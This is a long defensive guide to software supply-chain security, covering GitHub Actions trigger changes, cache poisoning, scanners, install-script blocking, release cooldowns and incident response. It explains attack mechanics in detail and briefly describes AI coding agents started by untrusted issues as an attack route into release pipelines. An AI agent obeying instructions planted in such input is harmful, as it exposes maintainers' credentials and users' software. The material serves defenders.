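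GitHub has made four changes that affect this step. The first, in effect since 8 December 2025, makes every pull_request_target run take its workflow file from the default branch, so an attacker can no longer choose an old branch with a weaker copy. GitHub also changed how it protects environments, which can hold secrets and release them only to runs on certain branches. It used to check these branch restrictions against the name of the pull request's source branch, which an outsider can choose. It now checks them against the reference on which the run executes.

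For pull_request_target jobs, GitHub checks an environment's branch rules against the default branch. A job of this type that names an environment open only to main can therefore still get its secrets, so a branch rule can't replace a person's approval. When GitHub changed which reference it checks, some workflows broke because their branch rules no longer matched. GitHub mentioned turning the rules off as a last resort, at the risk of exposing the secrets.

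The second change came on 18 June 2026 with version 7 of actions/checkout, the standard action for fetching code. Under pull_request_target, it stops with an error if the workflow asks for any of the following:

- the fork's repository
- the proposed version of the code, or the version with the proposal merged in
- the commit hash of either version

It also refuses in a workflow_run workflow if a pull request event started the earlier workflow. According to GitHub, the change does not stop a workflow from fetching the same code with a git command, or from fetching code from an unrelated repository. It also does not cover workflows that start when someone posts a comment, which is why the new version did not prevent the August attack on openapi-react-query-codegen.

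A project can opt out with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` setting. GitHub kept this option for workflows that need both the outsider's code and a secret, such as coverage reports that depend on a private registry, and named it so that reviewers would notice it. The likely mistake is adding the setting just to make the error go away.

GitHub planned to extend the refusal to older supported versions on 16 July, but then moved the date. By August, InfoQ was reporting that the change had reached "pipelines that pinned an earlier release", though according to GitHub's description, that is true only of workflows that refer to a major version by its tag, such as v4. A workflow that pins the action to a commit hash, which is good protection against moved tags, keeps the old behaviour until someone upgrades it.

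The third change lets administrators control who and what can start a workflow. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, reports that these workflow execution protections became generally available on 17 September, after three months in preview. Administrators list the permitted people, roles and automated accounts, or the permitted events, and GitHub checks the list before a run begins. A rule can apply to a single workflow file, so a team can restrict its deployment workflow to a few people and still let every contributor run the tests.

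Allowing only listed users to start a workflow also helps against stolen accounts. Previously, anyone with write access could start one, and campaigns such as wfx-loot relied on that. A token stolen from somebody on the list would still work. Fiedler and Larson say that an organisation on a paid plan can set one policy for all its repositories, while one on the free plan must configure each repository separately. They advise checking what a policy would block before enforcing it.

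The fourth change uses the same mechanism to block pull_request_target by default in public repositories. GitHub postponed enforcement from 2 November to 2 December 2026 and scheduled two two-hour trials in November, during which affected workflows would fail. Private and internal repositories keep the old default. Owners who need the trigger can allow it for particular workflow files. Allowing it for the whole repository is riskier, because anyone who later adds a badly written workflow that uses it would get no warning.

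None of the four changes fixes a permitted workflow that puts a branch name or title directly into a command. An outsider who finds such a workflow can still use any token and secrets available to the job.

### Taking away write access to the cache

If an outsider's code does run in a trusted context, the next defence is to stop it from saving files that a release job might restore. Since 26 June 2026, GitHub has issued a read-only cache credential when two conditions are both true:

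1. Someone who is not a collaborator on the repository can trigger the event.
2. The run takes its code and its cache from the default branch.

Because the limit is in the credential, malware that steals the credential and contacts the cache service directly should face it too. The table shows the result for a project whose default branch is main:

| What starts the run | Cache it saves to | Can it write there? |
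|---|---|---|
| A push to main | Main's | Yes |
| A schedule, a manual start (workflow_dispatch) or a call from another program (repository_dispatch) | Main's | Yes |
| The delete, registry_package and page_build events | Main's | Yes |
| pull_request_target | Main's | No |
| A comment on an issue or pull request (issue_comment) | Main's | No |
| workflow_run, after a fork's pull request | Main's | No |
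| A new issue | Main's | No (inferred from the two conditions) |
| pull_request | The pull request's own | Yes |
| A release | The release tag's own | Yes |
| A push to another branch | That branch's own | Yes |

The rows for manual and scheduled runs apply to runs on main. All these runs can still read main's cache, so a poisoned entry that gets in by another route can spread.

The change causes little disruption for most projects. When the standard caching action cannot save, it prints a warning and the job continues. A project that filled its cache only from an untrusted trigger has to add another workflow to save the cache, for example one that runs on a push.

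A workflow with a trusted trigger can still process untrusted input. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* warns that an attacker who can influence a workflow with write access can still poison the cache. For example, a workflow that reads new issues every night can write to main's cache because only the project's own schedule starts it, but strangers wrote the text it handles.

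Maintainers can now limit cache access in trusted runs as well. In a public discussion, GitHub proposed a setting called cache-mode, which can be set to write, read or none for a whole workflow or a single job. Gooding (2026) reported in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* on 16 September that the setting was available. It covers the gap in the permissions block that left TanStack exposed.

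If the final version works as proposed, a test job set to "read" can use main's cache but cannot change it, and a release job set to "none" cannot restore anything from a cache. The "none" setting would also block caching that a maintainer had overlooked inside a shared action. But someone has to add these settings, and until then a test job that runs on every push presumably keeps write access to the cache.

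One participant in GitHub's discussion suggested that provenance attestations should mark any build that had read a cache entry. This would have marked the malicious TanStack packages, but also every harmless release built with a cache. Users could therefore have treated the mark as a reason to check further, but not as a sign of an attack.

### Building releases without a cache

A release job that restores no cache is safe from poisoned cache entries, however they got there. Skipping the cache would have stopped the attacks on Ultralytics and TanStack, and probably the one on Cline, even if every earlier protection had failed. It is the only one of these protections that GitHub has not made a default.

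Releases take longer this way because each one has to download its packages again, and a release may have to wait if the registry is unavailable. The delay matters little for a project that publishes a few times a week, but it matters more for a large project that builds many versions of a program for different systems.

trackr.live argues that turning the cache off is not the only valid choice. A project could let only trusted workflows fill the cache, or store the original package downloads instead of installed packages and verify them before use. GitHub has no built-in way to sign cache entries, so a company that wanted signatures would have to build its own system around the restore step.

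Cache entries are hard to verify because, as Khan found, unpacking one could overwrite files outside the cached folder. A poisoned entry might therefore replace the lockfile or the verification script before the job compares any hashes. The job would have to check the whole archive before unpacking it. For most projects, downloading the packages again is simpler.

A project can easily believe that it has turned caching off when it has not. *github actions security in python packages* counted 15,371 repositories that matched zizmor's rule for cache poisoning, again as an upper bound. There are several ways to make the mistake:

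- **Hidden caching.** The release workflow may contain no caching step but load a setup action that caches by default, as TanStack's did.
- **Files from another job.** If the release job publishes a program that a test job compiled with a cache, the poisoned files reach users anyway.
- **Old branches.** A release from an older branch uses that branch's copy of the workflow, which may still restore a cache.

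A clean build should also run in a separate workflow from publishing, a recommendation that snarky.ca's *How to publish to PyPI using GitHub Actions securely* attributes to the Python Software Foundation's security developer. The publishing job then only needs to upload a finished package. Because it does not install the project's dependencies or run its scripts, malware in them never runs on the runner that has permission to publish.

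This separation would have prevented the TanStack malware from requesting an OIDC token and uploading packages itself. But the malware could still have altered the package during the build, and the publishing job would then have uploaded it, so the project would also have needed the cache-free build. Separation would still have limited the attacker, who would have had to wait for a successful release and could have changed only the packages in it.

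### Four routes under the new defaults

Some of GitHub's changes help more than others against past attacks. The table covers a project that has accepted the new defaults but added no protection of its own. It assumes that GitHub's 2 December block took effect as scheduled and that the project uses a version of the checkout action that includes the new refusal.

| Route | What the defaults stop | What remains |
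|---|---|---|
| A pull request like the one at TanStack | The trigger, the fetching of the code and the cache write | Projects that allow the trigger can still lose the job's token and secrets |
| An AI agent that an issue starts | The cache write (inferred) | The agent's own credentials, and agents that run on a schedule |
| A malicious dependency in a job that a push starts | Nothing | The whole route through the cache |
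| A pull request on GitHub Enterprise Server | Possibly the fetching of the code (inferred) | The trigger, and probably the cache write |

The attack used on TanStack no longer works on GitHub's main service. According to trackr.live, TanStack's workflow fetched the version of the code with the pull request merged in, which the new checkout action refuses to do. Even if a maintainer allowed the trigger and opted out of the refusal, the run could not save anything in main's cache. In an old or private repository, however, the outsider's code might still get access to a token with write access or a useful secret.

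The changes to checkout and pull_request_target do not affect an agent that responds to issues, because the agent does not need to fetch code from a fork. The read-only cache should still keep an attack like the one on Cline from reaching the release. GitHub does not list new issues as a trigger in its announcement, but they meet both conditions for the read-only cache, because anyone can open an issue on most public repositories and the resulting run uses the default branch.

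According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), agents that use GitHub's own system run with read-only access by default, and separate jobs with limited rights make any changes. This protection does not cover write permissions that a maintainer grants directly or custom jobs that the maintainer adds. Removing an agent's shell access remains more dependable when the task does not need a shell.

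A malicious dependency remains the weakest point, because a test job triggered by a push can still write to the main branch's cache. Setting the test job's cache access to "read" should close this route, as would building the release without a cache. Neither measure helps if the release build installs the same malicious package.

GitHub says the default block on pull_request_target does not apply to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. It announced the read-only cache only for its main service and a version that stores data in a chosen region, so trackr.live advises administrators to test what their own server does. The new checkout action might work there, because workflows load it as a separate component, but someone would probably have to make it available first.

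Few companies let the public open pull requests on such servers, so the danger from strangers is usually smaller. An attacker would more likely get in through a contractor's stolen account or a malicious dependency, and could then try the same cache poisoning that worked at TanStack.

### A safe arrangement

A project that wants to test outsiders' code, comment on the results and publish releases can divide the work among four jobs:

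| Job | What starts it | Code it runs | Credentials | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | pull_request | The outsider's | Read-only token, no secrets | The pull request's own |
| Comment | workflow_run, when the test ends | The project's | A token that can only comment | None |
| Build | A maintainer, on main | The project's and its dependencies' | Read-only token | None |
| Publish | The end of the build | An upload tool | Permission to request an OIDC token, after a person approves | None |

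The test job can fail, waste time or save malware in its own cache without affecting the other three jobs. It writes its results to a small file. The comment job checks the values in this file, but never runs the file or puts its contents into a command. It also doesn't need to fetch the outsider's code.

TanStack's two jobs were also separate, but both ran under `pull_request_target`. After the attack, TanStack switched to the ordinary `pull_request` trigger. Workflows run by that trigger cannot comment on pull requests from forks, but a separate workflow could post the comments.

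The build job installs the versions in the lockfile and passes the finished package to the publishing job. The approval step lets a maintainer ask why a release is about to happen, but it doesn't provide an easy way to tell whether the package contains malicious code. If some tests need a secret, the project can add a fifth job for them, which a maintainer starts by hand after reading the proposed code.

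### Finding weak workflows and fixing every copy

Large companies can have thousands of workflow files, so they need software to find the ones that break these rules. Fares and colleagues compared nine open-source scanners that read workflow files without running them. They started with 30 tools and dropped those that were no longer maintained, needed an online service or mainly demonstrated attacks.

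The researchers grouped the scanners' 83 rules into ten kinds of weakness, including privileged triggers, injected commands and files that a workflow uses without checking them. They ran every scanner on their collection of 2,722 company workflows. To measure the scanners' accuracy, two researchers separately searched 54 of the workflows by hand, and a third settled any disagreements.

No scanner covered all ten weaknesses. Scanners that looked for the same weakness differed substantially in how many real cases they found and how many false alarms they raised, so more alerts did not mean a better scanner. Most scanners were fast enough to run on every change. Fares and colleagues recommend combining scanners that complement each other.

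The results may be somewhat out of date. The workflows date from February 2026, but the scanner versions are from the first half of 2025 and predate most of the attacks described above. The sample of 54 workflows is also small for judging rare weaknesses, and the comparison left out CodeQL, GitHub's own scanner, because part of it is not open source.

CodeQL has a rule specifically for cache poisoning, which flags workflows that fetch untrusted code and then save a cache in the default branch's context. trackr.live recommends the rule but doesn't claim that it would have caught TanStack's workflow, since nobody has published a test of the current rule on the old workflow file.

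Finding a weakness on the main branch is only part of the repair. Ma and colleagues, who found the same weaknesses surviving on so many release branches, began with 1,903,191 commits that had changed workflow files. They ran zizmor on each file before and after the change, and counted a commit as a security fix if it removed at least one weakness and introduced none. This gave them 69,865 fixes in 24,238 projects. They then scanned the projects' release branches for the weaknesses that the maintainers had fixed on the default branch:

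| State of the release branch | Branches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still has the weakness | 224,392 | 47.3% |
| No longer has it | 78,907 | 16.6% |
| Does not contain the workflow | 171,191 | 36.1% |

The vulnerable branches belonged to 7,172 projects, or about 30% of the total, with an average of 31 branches each. Only 19,476 of the repaired branches showed signs that a maintainer had deliberately carried the fix over, and half of those repairs took more than 243 days.

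These figures depend on zizmor's accuracy. The researchers checked its results by hand on 200 workflow files and found that 96.8% of its alerts were correct and that it had found 99.1% of the weaknesses. But a correct alert does not mean that an attacker could exploit the branch. In a sample that gave less weight to old branches, only 53.7% of the vulnerable branches had received a commit in the previous two years, and perhaps nobody will ever build from some of the others.

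Dangerous triggers remained on 33% of the branches that should have received the fix. This has mattered less for pull_request_target since December 2025, when GitHub began ignoring the copies of those workflows on old branches. But a push to an old release branch still runs that branch's own workflow. Among such branches, 92% still referred to actions by a movable tag or branch, 94% still let the checkout action save the repository token to disk, and 82% still gave the token more rights than it needed. Maintainers who release a security update for an old version may therefore build it with the project's least protected pipeline.

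Ma and colleagues also built WorkflowBP, a tool that carries fixes over automatically. In a test on 12,000 unrepaired files, it produced a repair that passed its checks for 67.9%, compared with 18.0% for copying the original change as is and 49.5% for asking a language model to rewrite the file. The researchers sent 176 of the repairs to project maintainers, who confirmed or fixed 44. A maintainer who no longer supports an old branch could get the same protection by deleting that branch's workflow files.

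### What the logs record about the cache

A team that has made these changes may still want to check for cache tampering. GitHub's audit log omits cache saves, but according to trackr.live it does record deletions made through GitHub's API, including each entry's key and branch. An attacker who fills the cache to force out genuine entries makes no API deletion request, so those removals probably aren't logged either.

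A team that saves snapshots of its cache entry list can look for a new entry under a key that its release job uses, especially one that appears soon after the old entry vanished. It can then check which workflows were running at that time. At best, this identifies suspect runs, because a busy project may have several in progress at once, and dependency-update bots also create many harmless entries.

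With the read-only rule in place, a warning about a refused cache save is now worth investigating as a possible sign of an attack if the workflow should never save a cache. Malware that bypasses the standard caching action might not trigger the warning.

Monitoring software on the runner can report a program that reads another program's memory, or a build that contacts an unfamiliar address. The TanStack malware did both, and sent what it stole to servers of the messaging service Session, which a build ordinarily has no reason to contact. trackr.live recommends recording connections without blocking any at first, then blocking all but the approved ones. A team that blocks too early will interrupt legitimate builds and may turn the monitor off.

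## Screening and delaying new dependency versions

Separating jobs does not protect a release if its own build installs a malicious package. To prevent that, a project has to control which versions its builds select, where they download packages from and which code runs during installation.

### Fixing the version

A project whose lockfile pinned LiteLLM to 1.82.6 would have kept installing that version throughout the March attack. If a lockfile records only version numbers, without hashes, the installer would accept a different file with the same version number. But Trent (2026) reports in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* that PyPI no longer accepts new files for older releases, even from someone with a stolen publishing token.

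The protection lapses whenever someone updates the lockfile. If a developer or an update bot does this while a malicious version is on the registry, the lockfile records the malicious file's hash, and later builds install that file.

Pinning a reusable action to its full commit hash protects a workflow from moved tags, like those of tj-actions and trivy-action. But the pin covers only the action's own code, and many actions install other software. An action that downloads the latest release of a scanner can later run different code under the same pin, and so can one that refers to another action by its tag. The team has to read the action and pin the versions of whatever it fetches. It also has to check that each new hash belongs to an official release, because a hash can point to a commit in someone else's fork.

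### Blocking install scripts

If a build does download a malicious version, blocking install scripts removes one way for the code to start. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) lists three things that npm 12 no longer does without permission:

- run a dependency's install scripts, or compile its native code automatically
- install dependencies from Git repositories
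- install dependencies from other web addresses

The rule on Git repositories closes a gap in the older option for disabling install scripts. According to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026), a Git dependency could use its own settings file to replace the program that npm used to fetch code. An attacker could then run code even with install scripts turned off. The malicious TanStack packages started their malware through a Git dependency, so npm 12 would have blocked that trigger.

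Some packages need to run their scripts, for example to compile a component for the user's processor. A developer can approve these scripts, and npm records the approval in the project's package.json file, where reviewers can see it. By default, the approval applies only to one version, according to npm's *Config*, so a hijacked later version would need a new approval. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, keeps a list of approved package names, and an approval by name would also cover a hijacked version.

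Figures from Databricks, a data and AI company, suggest that this control matters most for hijacked packages. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports that Databricks researchers examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Legitimate packages that attackers had compromised made up 7% of these but accounted for more than 99% of the recorded download exposure. Attackers had added or changed an install script in 78% of the compromised versions.

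Attackers can respond by putting the malware in code that runs when a program loads the package. The npm package indexed-btree did this and had millions of downloads, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026). The malicious Python packages of LiteLLM and Mistral did not need install scripts either, so the npm change does little to protect AI development in Python.

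OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* predicts that developers with deadlines will approve scripts without reading them. As a precedent, it cites VS Code, where attackers kept using automatic tasks after Microsoft turned them off by default in January 2026. The comparison is weaker for build pipelines, where no one is there to answer a prompt. npm skips an unapproved script with a warning, and approving it requires a change to the repository.

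### Mirrors and malware scanners

A company can also make its builds download packages from an internal mirror, its own server that stores copies from the public registries. The mirror can refuse unapproved packages and enforce one rule for every installer. Enforcing one rule is hard on individual machines because npm lets a project's settings or a single command override the user's settings.

A mirror that copies any new version on request does no screening. It can also keep serving a malicious version after the public registry has deleted it, which is why Mistral warned its users to check their mirrors.

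Registries have begun to screen packages themselves. In July 2026, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would scan every new version before anyone could install it. The scan normally takes about five minutes, and npm then publishes the version, blocks it or holds it for human review. Some legitimate security tools look like malware, so npm asks their maintainers to declare what the tools do.

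Scanning will catch some malware, but it may not catch most new attacks. OpenSourceMalware's *npm prepublication malware scanning* points out that Shai-Hulud and its successors spread through npm when the registry was, by its own account, already scanning every version. A month after the July announcement, ten malicious versions of openapi-react-query-codegen still reached users. Attackers also disguise their code. Databricks found signs of concealment in 72% of the malicious packages.

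Tools such as npm audit compare a project's dependencies with published security advisories, so they miss a malicious version until someone has found and reported it. GitHub added a large public collection of malware reports to its advisory database in August, but Aleinikov notes in *npm Supply Chain Attack Mitigation That Actually Works* (2026) that an advisory still comes after the attack.

### How a release cooldown works

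A release cooldown gives researchers and scanners time to find malware in a new version before a build installs it. The installer ignores any version younger than a set age and selects the newest one that is old enough.

Suppose a build that accepts new versions of Axios ran at 02:00 UTC on 31 March 2026. The malicious version 1.14.1 had been on npm since 00:21, so an installer that required versions to be at least an hour old would have accepted it. With a one-day minimum, the installer would have used an older, clean version. npm deleted 1.14.1 before it was a day old.

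The same calculation works for the other attacks. The one-hour column shows the share of installations the delay would have prevented if downloads were spread evenly over the period:

| Malicious release | Time available | One hour | One day | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 44 minutes | 58% | All | All |
| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 31 minutes | 40% | All | All |
| Axios | 2 hours 54 minutes | 34% | All | All |
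| Cline | About 8 hours | 13% | All, if withdrawn | All, if withdrawn |
| TanStack | Several hours | Those in the first hour | All | All |

The March figure for LiteLLM uses PyPI's times. If LiteLLM's own estimate of 40 minutes is right, a one-hour delay would have been enough. When the pnpm project introduced its cooldown, it wrote that registries remove most malicious versions within an hour, but these attacks lasted longer. By PyPI's times, a one-hour delay would still have allowed about 72,000 of the 119,000 downloads in March.

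The table assumes that somebody detects the malware during the delay and that the registry then removes it. Publishing a newer clean version without removing the malicious one is not enough. Cline's clean version came eight hours after the unauthorised one, so under a one-day rule it would also have become eligible eight hours later. If the unauthorised version had stayed on npm, it would have been the newest eligible version during those eight hours, and the cooldown would have directed users to it.

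A one-day delay is too short for some attacks. The false torchtriton package stayed on PyPI for about five days in 2022. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week. No practical delay protects against malware that goes unnoticed for years. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023.

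### Support in the main installers

The two npm installers and the two most common Python ones support these controls to different degrees:

| | npm | pnpm | pip | uv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | By default | By default | Experimental since version 26.1 | In projects that uv manages |
| Install scripts | Blocked by default since July 2026 | Blocked by default since January 2025 | Wheels have none | Wheels have none |
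| Cooldown | Optional since February 2026 | One day by default since April 2026 | Optional since January 2026 | Optional, as a number of days since December 2025 |

pip at first accepted only a fixed date, which a team had to keep moving forward. Version 26.1 also accepts a number of days, according to PyPA's *Announcement*. uv's users have to turn the cooldown on themselves, and its developers closed a proposal to make three days the default, which CodSpeed's *feat* records.

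pnpm's default is less strict than it sounds. blog.stephane-robert.info writes that pnpm 11 installs no version less than 24 hours old. But according to the release notes in *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, if pnpm selects a version that is too new under the default setting, it adds that version to a list of exceptions and continues. It checks versions already in the lockfile more strictly and stops if one breaks the rule.

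That check can interrupt harmless work. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a build that failed because an indirect dependency was less than five hours old. The package releases a new version almost every day, so the problem is likely to recur. When npm's cooldown blocks a version, the error message reads as if the version does not exist, as an example in JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* shows. A developer who doesn't recognise the cause may turn the cooldown off.

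Update bots need a cooldown too, because they write new versions into lockfiles. Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, has waited three days by default since July 2026 (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*). But for actions, it measures a release's age from the date of the commit behind the tag, so a release published yesterday from a 100-day-old commit passes immediately.

A cooldown also protects only the machines and commands that use it, and OpenAI had not yet applied its cooldown to the two computers infected through TanStack. Even on a protected project, a developer can bypass the cooldown by installing a package outside the project's folder. VS Code now delays automatic extension updates by two hours, but it exempts trusted publishers, including OpenAI, so updates to a hijacked OpenAI extension would not be delayed.

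### Delays and security fixes

Some new versions fix vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and a cooldown leaves users exposed to them for longer. Willison (2025) called this the one counter-argument to cooldowns and recommended watching security advisories for urgent fixes.

Most tools now have an exemption for such fixes, but they handle it differently:

- **Dependabot** proposes security updates immediately.
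- **pnpm** can add the first repaired version to its exceptions when a developer asks it to fix known weaknesses.
- **npm** keeps the vulnerable version, reports an error and leaves the developer to make an exception.

Exempting one version of a package from the cooldown is safer than exempting the whole package. npm's exemption list uses package names, so an entry added for an urgent fix also lets through every later version, including a hijacked one, until someone removes the entry. Cargo, Rust's package manager, is testing a cooldown without such a list. A developer who needs a new version requests it by its exact number, and the lockfile records the choice.

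The number of fixes is growing quickly. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them.

If that share applies to this year's entries, attackers have exploited about 1,400 of them, or roughly 30 a week so far this year. These cover all kinds of software, and most projects use only a few of the affected products. A three-day delay harms a project only if an attacker can reach the vulnerable code in that project and attacks during those three days. For the other 98.6% of entries, waiting three days does little harm.

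Hijacked packages are rarer than vulnerable ones. The Databricks figures imply about 380 hijacked packages on npm in eleven months, or eight a week, though most came in a few large waves. But a malicious version can steal credentials from every machine that runs it, whereas a vulnerability does no harm until an attacker finds and exploits it. This difference favours delaying routine updates.

The figures also support installing urgent fixes without the usual delay. If the total number of vulnerabilities has doubled and the exploited share has stayed the same, the number exploited has doubled too. A team could wait three to seven days before installing ordinary releases, but install a fix immediately when an advisory reports active attacks or a serious weakness in code that outsiders can reach. Exempting every security fix is simpler, but as AI finds more flaws, a growing share of releases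 will include security fixes and skip the wait.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* correctly argues that a package's age does not show that it is safe. Malware that stays dormant until it reaches the right target could outlast any delay. Sonatype sells tools that screen packages, so it has a commercial interest in promoting screening over delays. A team can use both, and GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* presents the delay as one of several layers of defense and says it does little against dormant backdoors or a compromised build system.

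### If everyone waited

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects to cooldowns on moral and practical grounds. A cooldown works because other people install the new version first, and some of them get hacked. If everyone adopted the same delay, there might be no early victims to raise the alarm, and the malware would reach everyone when the delay ended.

In a forum thread about the article, the commenter who wrote the original cooldown proposal (evidently Woodruff) replied that users rely on security companies rather than victims to detect malware. These companies scan new packages as soon as they appear and have a commercial reason to find malware first. The reply cites Trivy and LiteLLM as examples.

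Scanners can detect some malicious releases without relying on early victims to notice them. StepSecurity's scanner, for example, detected the TanStack attack. LiteLLM is a doubtful example, because FutureSearch, which first reported that malware, does not sell package scanning. At Ultralytics, users noticed that their processors were overloaded. Even if everyone delayed installing new versions, malware that looks harmless until it runs on a particular machine might remain undetected when the delay ended. Researchers can reduce this risk by running new packages on isolated machines, and companies can do the same with test systems that hold no real credentials.

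The article proposes that registries hold every new release in an upload queue for a few days. During that time, scanners could examine the files and volunteers could test them. This would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, and nobody would have to configure anything. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing release.

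A queue could also notify all of a project's maintainers that a release was waiting. Before anyone could install them, TanStack's maintainers would have learned of 84 versions they had not meant to publish. At Axios, the second maintainer, who noticed the attack but could not stop it, could have objected while the release was in the queue.

The registry would need people to review urgent fixes, or the queue would delay those fixes for everyone. The article suggests charging companies for faster review and notes that the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, recently received $1.5 million from Anthropic, partly for supply-chain security. npm's pre-publication scan already works like a very short queue, but five minutes is only long enough for automated checks.

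## Limiting and cleaning up the damage after a compromise

A cooldown does not protect against malware that stays hidden for longer than the delay, so a company also needs to limit what malicious code can do once it runs. The blast radius is everything an attacker can reach from one compromised machine, account or build. A company largely sets it in advance by deciding which credentials each job gets.

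### The same malware in two pipelines

A hypothetical company sells access to an AI model, publishes a JavaScript SDK on npm, and offers a Mac application on its website. Its pipeline installs a hijacked package containing the TanStack malware. According to TanStack, that malware collected cloud credentials, npm and GitHub tokens, SSH keys, and tokens for Kubernetes and Vault, a program companies use to store secrets.

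Suppose first that every change to the main branch triggers a single job that installs the dependencies, runs the tests, signs the application and uploads both products. The job needs a repository token with write access, an npm token, the code-signing key, a cloud key for the download site and an API key for the model. The malware starts during installation. Even if the job loads the signing key only at the end, the malware can keep running in the background until the key is available.

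Now suppose the company splits the work into four jobs, each on its own temporary runner:

1. The test job installs all the dependencies, including those that only the tests need. Its model API key has a low spending limit, and it can read the build cache but not write to it.
2. The build job installs only what the products need. It uses no cache and has no secrets.
3. The signing job sends the finished application's hash to a signing service, which never releases the key.
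4. The publishing job uploads the products with short-lived credentials after a person approves the release.

What the malware can do in the second pipeline depends on whether it arrives in a test tool or in something the products need:

| | One job | Four jobs, malware in a test tool | Four jobs, malware in a product dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Can read and change it | Can read it | Can read it |
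| npm publishing rights | A token that works until someone revokes it | None | None |
| Signing key | A copy | None | None, but the service signs the altered application |
| Download site | A key that can replace the files | None | None |
| Model API key | The company's main key | The test key | The test key, because the tests install this package too |
| Next release | Can alter it | Cannot alter it | Can alter it |
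| After the company removes the package | Can still publish and sign from elsewhere | Can use the test key until someone revokes it | The same, and users still have the altered release |

The four jobs protect the company's most valuable credentials in both cases, but they protect its users only if the malware stays out of the build job. That is a reason to keep the build's dependency list short.

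The jobs also need to run on separate machines. The TanStack malware reached Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, through self-hosted runners, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The review does not say whether jobs shared those machines.

A job on a rented cloud machine can have cloud access even if its workflow file mentions no secrets, because any program on the machine can request the machine's assigned credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service. Cornelißen reports that the malware in LiteLLM's October release requested these credentials. A company can give its build machines no cloud permissions, or block the metadata service for jobs that do not need it.

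### Where each protection stops working

Short-lived credentials prevent an attacker from reusing a stolen credential later, but they don't stop malware that uses it immediately, as happened at TanStack.

An approver may accept a poisoned release that looks routine, as with npm's staged publishing. Comparing the release with a second build would reveal the tampering only if the second build does not install the same malware.

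An attacker can also steal the approver's identity, as happened at LiteLLM in October. LiteLLM's usual, stricter rule would still have protected releases after the theft of the two engineers' tokens, but not after the theft of the owner's. The effectiveness of a release rule therefore also depends on keeping administrator tokens out of automated systems.

A signing service prevents theft of the key, but it will still sign a malicious application if the build job produces one, because it cannot determine from a hash whether the application is safe. Its main advantage comes after an attack, because it can record every signature it makes and the company can compare that record with its releases. OpenAI had to infer from the timing of its workflow that the Axios malware had probably not copied its certificate. With a signing service, OpenAI could have ruled out a stolen key and checked for unexpected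 signatures, and it might not have needed to make its users update.

 

LiteLLM replaced the signing key for its container images two days after the malicious October release. Since mid-November it has used keyless signing, which relies on short-lived certificates, as npm's provenance does. Keyless signing would not have stopped the October release, because the company's own pipeline built that release.

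When a project replaces a key, users also have to decide whether the new one is genuine, which is hard if an attacker recently controlled the repository that announces it. A week after the change, LiteLLM reported that GitHub now showed the commit with the new key as verified, and published the key's fingerprint.

Outbound filtering lets a build machine contact only approved addresses. It would probably have stopped the October malware from sending data to the attacker, because the malware used an address that only resembled LiteLLM's own. The Hacker News reports that earlier that month the same attacker made LiteLLM's workflows send stolen tokens to webhook.site, a public service that developers use to test web requests. A filter might have allowed that traffic at a company whose own tests use the service.

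Filtering is weakest against services that every build needs, such as GitHub, which was the Trivy malware's fallback. A filter that checks only the address cannot distinguish the attacker's repository from the company's, and package registries present the same problem. In *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*, Trent (2026) recommends that builds download packages through a private mirror and have no direct connection to the public registries. Blocking that connection would also keep malware in a test job from publishing packages there, even if it found a token.

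### Why removing the package is not enough

Uninstalling a malicious package does not recover the credentials it has already stolen. Trent describes a campaign in which malware stole credentials even when the developer cancelled the installation, because the install script had already run.

The malware may also have left something behind. Trent mentions campaigns that added the attacker's own SSH keys to a machine, or put fake programs where the system would find them before the real ones. After the TanStack attack, Semgrep's *TanStack Router Packages Hit by Mini Shai-Hulud TheBeautifulSandsOfTime Supply Chain Attack* advised developers to look for unexpected files in a project's Claude Code and VS Code settings folders. Such files can contain commands that the tools run automatically, and anyone who copies the repository also gets the files.

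*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum about LiteLLM's compromised October release, tells users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling a clean version. Otherwise, the malicious startup file could presumably remain and run the malware again the next time Python started.

### The order of a response

A company that finds malware on a runner or a developer's computer can work in this order:

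1. Isolate the affected machines and stop using them.
2. Stop releases, including scheduled ones and automatic deployments.
3. Copy the logs to a place the attacker cannot reach.
4. Revoke every credential the malware could have reached, then issue new ones from a clean machine.
5. Delete the build caches, and any copies of the package in mirrors and container images.
6. Rebuild the machines and the products from clean inputs, and compare everything published since the compromise with its source code.

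Trent advises revoking credentials before any deep investigation, because attackers start using stolen cloud credentials quickly. Copying the logs first takes little time and need not delay revocation much.

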